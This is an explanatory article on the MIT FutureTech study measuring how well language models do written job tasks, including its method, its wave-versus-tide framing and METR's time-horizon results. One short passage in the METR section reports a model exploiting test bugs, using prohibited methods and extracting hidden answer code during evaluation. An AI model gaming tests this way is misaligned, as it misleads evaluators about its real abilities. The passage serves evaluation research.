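# The MIT FutureTech "rising tide" study of AI and job tasks

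## What the study asked and the ideas needed to follow it

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues measured how well large language models do the written parts of people's jobs and how quickly the models are improving. These models are programs, like the one behind ChatGPT, that take in text and produce text in reply. The researchers turned descriptions of job tasks into short written exercises, had 41 models complete them, and asked people with experience in each occupation to rate the answers.

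The nine authors are Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson, Martin Fleming, Jonathan Rosenfeld, Adam Kuzee, Brittany S. Harris, Harry Lyu, Meiri Anto and Wensu Li. All belong to MIT FutureTech, a research group formed by MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Lab and its Initiative on the Digital Economy. Thompson directs the group and Mertens led the study, according to Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school.

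The paper has two versions. The authors posted the first, dated March 2026, on 1 April. The second followed on 21 July 2026. It has more than three times as many ratings and changes several headline numbers, so figures quoted in the spring often differ from the current ones.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, and an unnamed technology company funded the study. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its wider support for the group includes a recommended grant of $13,277,348 over four years for Thompson's research at MIT on the trends and impacts of AI and computing, and a further $3.6 million for the same line of work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology AI Trends and Impacts Research* (2025). The funder lists both under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

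The study grew out of a disagreement about how much warning workers will get. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. According to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which announced the study's first version, AI could catch workers unprepared if the same held across the economy.

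Mertens and colleagues asked how AI progress is spread across job tasks. A new generation of models might improve sharply on a narrow set of tasks and not on the rest, or it might improve somewhat on nearly all of them. They also asked how fast the progress is, which is a separate question because broad improvement can be slow or fast.

### Occupations, tasks and task instances

The study is based on O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database of what people do at work. The North Carolina Department of Commerce develops it with a grant from the US Department of Labor. O*NET has 1,016 occupational titles, with detailed data for 923, and more than 19,000 task statements.

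A task statement is a sentence, usually short, about something that people in an occupation do. O*NET's *Task Statements*, the guide to the release that the study used, divides tasks into core and supplemental. A task is core if its relevance for the occupation is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at least 3.0, and supplemental otherwise.

O*NET lists 27 tasks for the occupation of waiters and waitresses. One is "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes," which is the kind of task the study covers because a language model can write out a bill. Most of the others involve moving about a dining room to clear dishes, stock the service area, escort customers to their tables or pour wine, which a language model cannot do.

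"Prepare checks" is still too vague to carry out or grade. The researchers needed a specific case, which they call a task instance. In the one they wrote from this statement, it is 5:45 p.m., the restaurant's payment system has just gone down, and a party of five wants three handwritten checks. Food is taxed at 8% and alcohol at 10%. Appetizers are half price before six, the manager has waived the charge for the nachos, one guest has a $15 gift card, and two of the checks share a plate of calamari. The calamari normally costs $12, so each of those two checks should include $3 for it. One model got this right. Another charged $6 on both checks, and the evaluator marked its answer down for factual errors.

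Each instance also has a task duration, which is the evaluator's estimate of how long a person would need to do it. Evaluators estimated five minutes for the restaurant checks, four hours for a status presentation for the customers of a delayed software project, and a week for designing a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturing firm. The evaluators know the work, but nobody timed a worker doing the exercise.

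The ratings run from 1 to 9. Unless a different threshold is named, an answer succeeds if it scores 7 or more, which the authors call minimally sufficient because it meets the task's minimum requirements and is usable without edits. The success rate is the share of answers that reach the threshold. A success rate of 60% on instances drawn from waiters' tasks would mean that evaluators accepted 60% of the models' answers to those written exercises. AI could not necessarily do 60% of a waiter's job, because most of the 27 tasks never became exercises.

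### The success–duration curve

The success–duration curve shows how the success rate changes as tasks get longer. It uses the duration and verdict for every answer, with duration on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical axis.

Task durations in the study range from minutes to days, so the study uses a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the duration by ten. Six minutes, one hour, ten hours and a hundred hours are evenly spaced. On an ordinary scale, the short tasks would be crowded together at the left edge.

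The vertical axis needs adjusting too, because a success rate must stay between 0% and 100%, while a sloping straight line eventually goes past both limits. Statisticians avoid this problem by using log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. Because log-odds can take any value, a straight line drawn through them always converts back to a possible success rate.

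At a success rate of 60%, the odds are 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.405. If making the task ten times longer lowers the log-odds by 0.27, they fall to 0.135. That corresponds to odds of about 1.14 and a success rate of about 53%, roughly seven percentage points lower than before.

The same subtraction lowers the success rate less near the ends of the scale. A model that starts at 95% has log-odds of 2.94, and subtracting 0.27 leaves it at a little under 94%. Plotted as percentages, the straight line becomes an S-shaped curve, steepest at 50% and level at the top and bottom.

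In symbols, the study's basic equation is

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(T)

where T is the task duration in hours. The number α is the log-odds of success on a one-hour task, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The number β is the slope: the change in log-odds when duration grows tenfold, −0.27 in the example. A slope close to zero gives a flat curve, on which long tasks are nearly as easy for the models as short ones. A large negative slope gives a steep curve, on which success drops away quickly as tasks lengthen.

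Mertens and colleagues justify this kind of curve by deriving its equation from a simple account of how work goes wrong. Suppose an instance requires N critical steps, each depending on the ones before, and a single fatal mistake spoils the result. Longer tasks contain more of these steps, with N = N₀ × T^γ, where N₀ is the number in a one-hour task and γ measures how quickly N grows with task length. A model completes B steps before its first fatal mistake, and it succeeds if B is at least N. B varies unpredictably from one answer to the next. If the logarithm of B follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one) with spread σ, the log-odds of success form a straight line against the logarithm of duration, with slope −γ/σ.

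On this account, a better model typically gets through more steps. This raises α without changing the slope, so the whole line shifts. A flat curve has two possible explanations. Long tasks may contain few extra dependent steps, which makes γ small. The authors emphasise this explanation when they compare different kinds of work. But the line is also flat if σ is large, which means that how far a model gets depends mostly on things other than the length of the task.

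### Waves and tides

The paper's opening diagram shows two ways a success–duration curve might change as new models come out. In the first, the curve is steep, so models succeed at nearly all tasks below a certain length and fail at nearly all tasks above it. Each new generation moves the curve to the right, toward longer tasks. Almost all the change is in tasks of intermediate length, where success rises abruptly, because models could already do much shorter tasks and still can't do much longer ones. The authors call this a crashing wave.

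In the second picture, called the rising tide, the curve is fairly flat and moves up. Models succeed somewhat more often at short tasks than at long ones, but performance doesn't collapse at any particular length. Each new generation raises the success rate by a similar amount at every task length.

The invented figures below illustrate the contrast. Both curves start at 60% for one-hour tasks, and in both cases the new models add 2 to the log-odds at every duration.

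| Curve | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep (slope −2), old models | 92% | 60% | 17% | 3% |
| Steep (slope −2), new models | 99% | 92% | 60% | 17% |
| Flat (slope −0.27), old models | 66% | 60% | 53% | 47% |
| Flat (slope −0.27), new models | 94% | 92% | 89% | 87% |

On the steep curve, success on ten-hour tasks rises by 43 percentage points, while six-minute tasks gain only 7 and hundred-hour tasks 14. On the flat curve, tasks of every listed length gain between 27 and 40 points. The underlying improvement is the same in both cases, and only the slope determines whether the gains are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across all of them. A still steeper curve would concentrate the gains further.

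The table also shows that "moving right" and "moving up" describe the same operation. On the steep curve, adding 2 to the log-odds shifts everything right by exactly a factor of ten, so ten-hour tasks now have the success rate that one-hour tasks had before. The same addition shifts the flat curve right by a factor of about 25 million, which is correct but almost uninformative. This is an extreme case of the reason Mertens and colleagues give for measuring progress by the change in success rates over time rather than by the growth in the length of task that models can handle.

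The authors present the wave and the tide as two ends of a continuum. No particular slope marks the point where one becomes the other, so two readers could agree on the slope of a curve and differ over what to call it. A measured curve can also be closer to the tide than an earlier one and still have a noticeable drop.

A rising tide, as defined here, can also be fast. Its speed depends on how much the log-odds rise each year, while the slope depends on how they fall as tasks get longer. If the improvement in the flat rows of the table took a year, someone whose work consists of ten-hour tasks would see the models go from failing almost half the time to failing about one time in ten. Mertens told Murray that a wave knocks over a few people on a beach, while a tide means "the water rising around everyone, step by step." This comparison describes how many people are affected and doesn't specify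 how quickly.

On the first question, Mertens and colleagues found little evidence of crashing waves in the written job tasks they studied. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer, and newer models did better on short and long tasks alike. On the second question, they found that the models' success rates are rising fast.

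## How the study was carried out

MIT FutureTech has more than 100 members, about half of them computer scientists and half economists, Thompson told Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*. The study draws on both fields. The researchers started with O*NET's task statements and had to decide which tasks to keep, how to turn them into exercises, which models to test and whose ratings to accept. GPT-4 selected the tasks, and GPT-5 wrote the exercises and checked them. People then judged both the exercises and the tested models' answers.

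The table shows how many O*NET tasks remained after each step.

| Step | Tasks left | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements in the O*NET release | 18,786 | 100% |
| Passed the time-saving screen | 11,768 | 62.6% |
| Had enough valid scenarios | 11,536 | 61.4% |
| Had ratings in the revised version | 6,648 | 35.4% |

The last drop reflects how far the survey has progressed rather than another filter. The researchers have been collecting ratings since September 2025 and call their findings preliminary.

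### Choosing the tasks

To leave out mainly physical tasks, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 estimate how much time a language model could save on each task.

The researchers told GPT-4 to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop, the usual software and a powerful text-only language model. GPT-4 then placed each task in one of five bands by how much time the model would save the worker with no loss of quality. The lowest band covered savings of 10% or less, and the instructions gave surgery and hands-on equipment repair as examples. The highest covered savings of more than 75%, with email drafting as an example. The researchers dropped the 7,018 tasks in the lowest band.

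GPT-4 also estimated the time saved by a language model connected to specialised software and by one that handles images and sound. The researchers did not use those estimates to select tasks, so a task that AI could speed up only with such additions did not qualify.

A saving of 10% is a low threshold, and Mertens and colleagues contrast it with the 50% that Eloundou and colleagues used in a similar screen in 2024. A largely physical task can pass because of its paperwork. In the instructions to GPT-4, the example for the second-lowest band is a scientific experiment in which the model helps only to document the protocol. The estimates are also forecasts, because the researchers told GPT-4 to count technology likely to reach the market within one to two years. Including a task in the study therefore shows only that GPT-4 expected a language model to help with some part of it, not that a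 model could do most of it.

### Writing the scenarios

GPT-5 wrote six scenarios for each remaining task. Each scenario had to describe a single coherent situation from everyday work, hard enough for an experienced worker but no more academic than the occupation normally requires. Scenarios for manual trades had to use plain language, and technical details could appear only where the job needed them. Each scenario could be about 150 words at most, so that evaluators didn't have too much to read, and a good answer had to fit within three pages.

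GPT-5 then ran three checks on every scenario. The first was whether a model could produce the result by writing alone. Drafting an invitation would pass this check, but sending it would not.

The next check was for missing information, such as a report that the scenario mentioned but did not include. A model might invent the contents of such a report, leaving evaluators to rate a guess. Facts that a model could know from its training or find online did not count as missing. Because of this check, the models began each exercise with everything they needed. In a real workplace, Murray reports, that information may be incomplete, difficult to bring together or subject to regulation.

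Finally, GPT-5 estimated how much of the O*NET task each scenario represented, in bands from 0–10% to 90–100%. Home health aides, for example, help clients to bathe, eat and dress, so a scenario about writing a procedure for helping someone eat covers almost none of that work. Drafting a user manual, however, is nearly all of a technical writer's task of writing documentation. The researchers kept scenarios that represented a meaningful portion of the task.

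When a scenario failed a check, GPT-5 wrote another and checked it, for up to ten rounds per task. The researchers dropped 232 tasks for which GPT-5 could not produce enough valid scenarios. That left 11,536 tasks with six scenarios each, or 69,216 scenarios in all.

The coverage check did not remove every scenario that replaces an activity with a plan for it. For example, one O*NET task is "Assist students who need extra help with their coursework outside of class." In its scenario, a tutor must outline how to spend a 30-minute video call with a student with dyslexia who has to revise an essay by the next day. The model writes only the plan. The evaluator estimated the duration at 30 minutes, the same as the call, so the estimate may describe the tutoring session rather than the planning.

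GPT-5 had a further role in the study, because it was also one of the models that answered the scenarios.

### The models and their answers

The 41 models came out between June 2023 and August 2025. The researchers chose them to cover a range of sizes and ages, and to balance proprietary models (21) with open-weight ones (20). Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training.

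| Group | Proprietary | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Big | GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen 3 235B, DeepSeek V3 |
| Medium | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Medium | Llama 4 Scout, GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 3 32B |
| Small | Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini | Qwen 3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B |
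| Wild cards | o3, GPT-5 with thinking enabled, o4-mini, GPT-5 nano | DeepSeek R1, Granite 3.3 2B, QwQ 32B, Gemma 3 1B |
| Old | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3 | Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B, Qwen 2 7B, Qwen 2 72B |

Big models typically have at least 200 billion parameters, medium ones between 30 and 120 billion, and small ones fewer than 20 billion. Companies often keep the size of their proprietary models secret, so the researchers assigned some of those to a size group based on their general class. The wild cards are mostly reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and very small models.

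This pool includes some of the strongest models of mid-2025 but also much weaker ones, such as Gemma 3 1B, which has about one billion parameters, so an average over it understates what the best models of the time could do. For trends over time, Mertens and colleagues use only the frontier models of each quarter. They list three for the second quarter of 2024 (GPT-4, Claude Opus 3 and Qwen 2 72B) and ten for the third quarter of 2025. A model can stay on the list for several quarters, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did for the first three quarters of 2025. Other comparisons split the whole pool either by size, at 100 billion parameters, or by date, at the start of 2025. Sixteen of the models date from before 2025 and 25 from 2025, none later than August.

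Every model received the same instructions and ran on its default settings. The instructions named the occupation and the task and told the model that it currently held that job. They called for a clear, well-structured answer of at most 700 words, formatted as a web page. Because the wording was identical, differences in the ratings reflect the models rather than the prompt writer's skill. A company that adapted the instructions to its own work might get better answers.

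The models worked from the scenario alone and could not open spreadsheets, use company software or ask coworkers questions. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the study therefore leaves out work that depends on editing files or on repeated exchanges with other people.

For each task instance, an evaluator read answers from five of the 41 models, so any two models are compared mainly by their averages over different instances. The revised version has 60,845 ratings, an average of about 1,500 per model.

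### The evaluators

The researchers recruited evaluators through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and began collecting data on 22 September 2025. Participants had to live in the United States, have an approval rating of at least 75% on the platform and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. According to the first version of the paper, the experience requirement ruled out 21% of those who attempted the survey.

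The minimum of six months' experience is long enough to learn how a restaurant bill works, but rather short for judging a plan to develop a company's future managers. Some participants could also have exaggerated their experience. The researchers confirmed the work history of some participants in some occupations, and found no meaningful differences between those people's responses and those of others who had passed the survey's checks.

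Participants chose a task from a list for their occupation. They then saw a scenario and had to confirm that they understood it and that it was realistic and representative of the task. If someone found it unrealistic or unrepresentative, the researchers removed it for everyone and substituted another of the six GPT-5 had generated for that task. The researchers needed only two scenarios per task, and in the first version no task used up all six.

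In this step, someone who knew the job checked GPT-5's filtering. The check relied on only one person's opinion, though. In an early pilot, which made up 5.8% of the first version's data, the researchers did not ask whether the scenario was representative.

The participant then read the five answers and rated each on the nine-point scale, according to how a hypothetical manager would view it. The researchers did not tell participants that AI had written the answers, so opinions about AI were less likely to affect the ratings. Participants also estimated how long the task takes and reported how difficult it was and how often it came up in the job. Except in a small pilot, they estimated the duration after reading the answers, so an answer that looked quick or laborious could have influenced the estimate.

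At the end of the survey, the researchers asked participants whether they had enough information and context to judge the answers accurately. The researchers kept only the ratings from participants who agreed or strongly agreed that they did.

One person rated all five answers to an instance, so the five ratings are not independent. For example, a strict evaluator may mark all of them down. The researchers account for this by grouping each participant's ratings when they calculate margins of error. This generally makes the margins wider than they would be if every rating came from a different person.

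Participants saw the answers in a fixed order until 4 February 2026 and in a random order after that. The fixed order could raise or lower the ratings of a model that always appeared in the same place. In the revised version, 12,640 ratings come from the earlier period and 48,205 from the later one.

### What the evaluators had to judge

The restaurant exercise is one of the few published examples with a single correct answer. The three checks work out as follows.

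Check A covers a $14 burger, a $16 pasta, two $11 cocktails and half of the calamari, which comes to $3. The food adds up to $33, plus 8% tax of $2.64. The cocktails add up to $22, plus 10% tax of $2.20. The total is $59.84.

Check B has a salmon at $22 and the free nachos, which aren't taxed. Tax of $1.76 brings the bill to $23.76, and the $15 gift card reduces it to $8.76. Check C has the other half of the calamari at $3 and a beer at $6. Tax is 24 cents on the calamari and 60 cents on the beer, for a total of $9.84.

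| | Correct answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Check A | $59.84 | $63.08 |
| Check B | $8.76 | $8.76 |
| Check C | $9.84 | $13.08 |
| All three | $78.44 | $84.92 |

The faulty answer lists half a portion of calamari at 50% off for $6. The model halved the $12 menu price only once, when it should have halved it twice, for happy hour and for sharing. With tax, each of the two checks is $3.24 too high, a total of $6.48. The rest of the answer is right, including the separate tax rates, the free nachos and the gift card. But a waiter could not hand over the checks as they were, so the case fits the researchers' account of failure through a single fatal mistake.

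Other exercises leave much more to the evaluator's judgement. In one, a systems administrator has to plan a training session of 60 to 90 minutes for 25 staff whose company is moving to new login and file-sharing systems. The session must include a live demonstration, a practical exercise, a quick-reference guide, a short quiz and support for a visually impaired participant. The weaker of two published answers mostly turned these requirements into headings, and its guide and quiz were each a single line of link text that led to nothing. The evaluator found it confusing and incomplete. The better answer divided 70 minutes among seven parts and gave steps for the main exercises, but in place of the guide and quiz it had only a statement that staff would receive links to them.

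In a third example, a hotel manager has to schedule a weekend's shifts within a limit of 760 working hours. The weaker answer listed shifts by department and stated that they met the limit, without adding up the hours. They come to 402, so the claim was true, but the evaluator found the answer confusing and thought it missed steps. The better answer gave each worker's hours and a total of 514. Both schedules met the limit, so the main difference was whether a manager could use the schedule and see that it did.

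Most long tasks in the study are open-ended in this way. The week-long example comes from the O*NET task "Devise programs to develop executive potential among employees in lower-level positions." In the scenario, a manufacturing firm with 1,200 employees loses 18% of its frontline supervisors each year. The chief operating officer wants a nine-month programme called "Emerging Leaders" for promising hourly and junior salaried staff, who work across three shifts at two sites. The budget is $150,000, participants can spend no more than 10% of their working time on the programme, and the workforce has a union.

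The answer has to set unbiased selection criteria and design a programme for 20 to 30 people, with $5,000 to $7,500 for each. Each participant must get an initial assessment, feedback from colleagues, mentoring by executives, three demanding assignments tied to the firm's targets and a final improvement project. The answer also needs a curriculum, a role for the participants' managers, measures of success after six and twelve months, and a plan for risks such as gaps in shift coverage.

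The models had 700 words for this programme, the same as for the restaurant checks. A long task in this study is therefore one with a short brief that would take a person a long time. It doesn't require the model to write a long document or work continuously for days. A training specialist would probably spend part of the week talking to supervisors and the union, while the models had only the facts in the brief. The design has no total to check, so the evaluator has to decide whether a manager would accept it.

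Tasks this long are uncommon. In the first version's data, half of the durations were 2.5 hours or less, and about one in ten was 30 hours or more.

### Exclusions and the final sample

The survey contained four attention checks, questions meant to catch people who were not reading carefully. The researchers excluded anyone who failed more than one (9.8% of participants in the first version). They also excluded people who gave nearly the same rating to everything, estimated implausible durations, spent very little time on the pages or contradicted themselves.

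These rules removed 43.0% of the data in the revised version, compared with about 35% in the first, and the researchers collected new ratings to replace what was removed. Exclusions on this scale suggest that many of the raw ratings were careless or unreliable. They also mean that the rules considerably affect which ratings remain. For example, the rule against repetitive ratings catches people who click without reading, but it could also remove a careful evaluator who thought most of the answers were about equally good.

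The attention rule was less strict than it appears from the overall figure, because the researchers kept people who failed one check. Those people supplied 24,680 of the final ratings, about 41%. Requiring a perfect record would have left 36,165 ratings.

The final sample has 60,845 evaluations of answers to 12,078 task instances, drawn from 6,648 O*NET tasks. The first version had 17,205 evaluations and just over 3,000 tasks. The design called for five answers to each instance, which would make 60,390 evaluations, 455 fewer than the reported total. Sending 91 instances to a second evaluator would explain the difference, which is less than 1% and too small to affect the results.

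The tasks with ratings are not a random sample of the 11,536 that qualified, because workers in some occupations are easier to find on Prolific than others. Mertens and colleagues compared the first version's sample with the full set of more than 900 occupations they intend to cover and found that it leaned towards white-collar work. Its occupations paid slightly less (a median of $29 an hour against $33) and required slightly less experience. Occupations that require postgraduate education were somewhat under-represented. The researchers think occupations that are harder to survey may also be harder to automate, in which case the study's success rates would be too high for the full set.

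## The case for crashing waves

Mertens and colleagues contrast their results with an older expectation, which they call "crashing waves," that AI masters long tasks abruptly. The works they cite for this view date from 2023 and 2025, before the label existed. The main evidence is a set of measurements by METR, which describes its results in terms of "time horizons" instead. The case combines an argument about how errors accumulate with measurements of AI systems doing software work.

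### Compounding error

If a task takes n dependent steps and any mistake causes the task to fail, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability pⁿ. A model with 99% accuracy per step completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, but a 100-step task 37% of the time.

Small gains per step therefore open up much longer tasks.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
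|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps a model can get through. If someone's work consists of thousand-step tasks, models will fail almost all of them until success per step reaches 99.5%. A further gain of half a percentage point then raises the models' success rate on these tasks from less than 1% to 90%. Someone who does ten-step tasks would hardly notice that gain, because the models could already do them.

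Mertens and colleagues trace this view to two works from 2023, one by Nouha Dziri and colleagues and the other by Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Dziri's group tested language models on problems such as multiplying long numbers, which take a chain of smaller calculations, and found that accuracy collapsed as the chain grew. LeCun's argument was about generating text in general. A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. If each token has a small chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance of a good answer shrinks exponentially with length. LeCun saw this as a basic limit of such models. His argument implies a crashing wave only if the error rate also keeps falling.

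The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent and that any one of them makes the whole task fail. People often notice and fix their mistakes, and a model that can do the same will succeed more often than the formula predicts. A weaker form of the argument still works if p is the chance of getting past a critical step, including any repairs.

The same arithmetic was behind an earlier dispute over model size. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that large models had "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lacked and which could not be predicted from the smaller models' results. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these apparent jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit number, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%. If only a fully correct number counts,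 its score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks much more like a sudden gain. But all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate, as it is for the restaurant checks.

### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs.

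"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One of these, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. The remaining seven are research problems in machine learning, all rated at eight hours. A computer can score the result of every task.

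METR timed paid professionals on most of the tasks to find out how long they take. The professionals had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's duration is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that suits times differing by multiples. For 21 tasks, METR had to use its researchers' estimates. Even so, its durations are much better supported than the evaluators' estimates in the MIT study.

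The AI systems are agents, which means that each model runs inside software that lets it carry out commands, look at the results and try again. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for each agent:

log-odds of success = b × (log h − log T)

T is the task's duration, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as T grows. When T equals h, the log-odds are zero, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The MIT researchers later used the same type of curve, but their main curve pools all the models, while METR fits a separate curve for each agent.

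Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Across the frontier models of those six years, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Growth appeared to have sped up since 2024. They calculated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continued and applied to real software work.

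A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements. METR also doesn't count every large amount of work as a long task. It treats solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Errors should therefore compound in METR's tasks.

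### How steep the curve is

Kwa and colleagues also calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, which was four to six times shorter than the length for 50%. The log-odds of success are 1.39 at 80% and 0 at 50%, so they fall by 1.39 as tasks become four to six times longer. That is a slope of about −1.8 to −2.3 for each tenfold increase in duration, compared with the −0.27 that the MIT researchers found. METR's curve is therefore close to the steep one in the earlier illustration of a wave, which had a slope of −2.

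The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation for METR's results in 2025. Perhaps an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 2^(−T/h)

With a horizon of 110 minutes, an agent would succeed at half of 110-minute tasks and a quarter of 220-minute ones. It would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to just over a minute and a half. This is compounding error, with each moment of human work treated as a step. It is attractive because a single number, the half-life, determines the whole curve.

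The measured curve is less steep than that. A constant failure rate would make the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR found a gap of four to six times. METR's repeated runs also count against the simplest form of the account. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR tested it on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Tasks of similar length evidently differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and its failures depend on those differences as well as on chance errors that accumulate during a task.

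Still, Kwa and colleagues found signs of the mechanism when they read records of failed runs. A GPT-4 model from late 2023 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of 31 failures, while o1, a later model, did so in only 2 of 32. Kwa and colleagues list greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons horizons have grown. Both would raise a model's chance of getting past each step.

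Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They compared METR's usual method, which gives each system its own slope, with a version in which all systems share one slope. The shared-slope version was better on 11 of 12 measures at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit. This is consistent with a steep curve that keeps its shape as it moves toward longer tasks.

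They then dropped the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task duration. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a model that becomes good enough for the short tasks is nearly good enough for the longer ones too, so progress in that part of METR's own data looks more like a rising tide.

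### METR's results in 2026

The estimates below come from somewhat different sets of tasks and methods of fitting, but the growth is far larger than those differences.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
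| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than doubled its horizon.

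The newest horizons were also the least certain. METR can only place a model's horizon between tasks that are easy for it and tasks that are hard for it, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein insisting that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. METR had already enlarged the set of tasks in January, but in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

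METR (2026) found a different problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited bugs in the tests or used prohibited methods. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more of this behavior than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs.

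The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remained untested.

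METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about twice as fast as the trend in the 2025 paper. At this pace, a 40-hour horizon would become a one-month horizon in a little over seven months.

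### Beyond software

This describes work in general only if the pattern also holds outside software. In July 2025, Thomas Kwa and his colleague Cheng compared horizons across domains. They found similar exponential growth elsewhere but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. On the crashing-wave view, AI would then affect occupations at different times. If horizons in one field are a hundred times shorter than in another and grow equally fast, the first field is about four years behind at the pace in the 2025 paper, or two years at the latest pace.

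METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since each comes with complete instructions and a clear test of success. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. In later work, METR found that success drops substantially when evaluators judge the result as a whole rather than by an automatic test.

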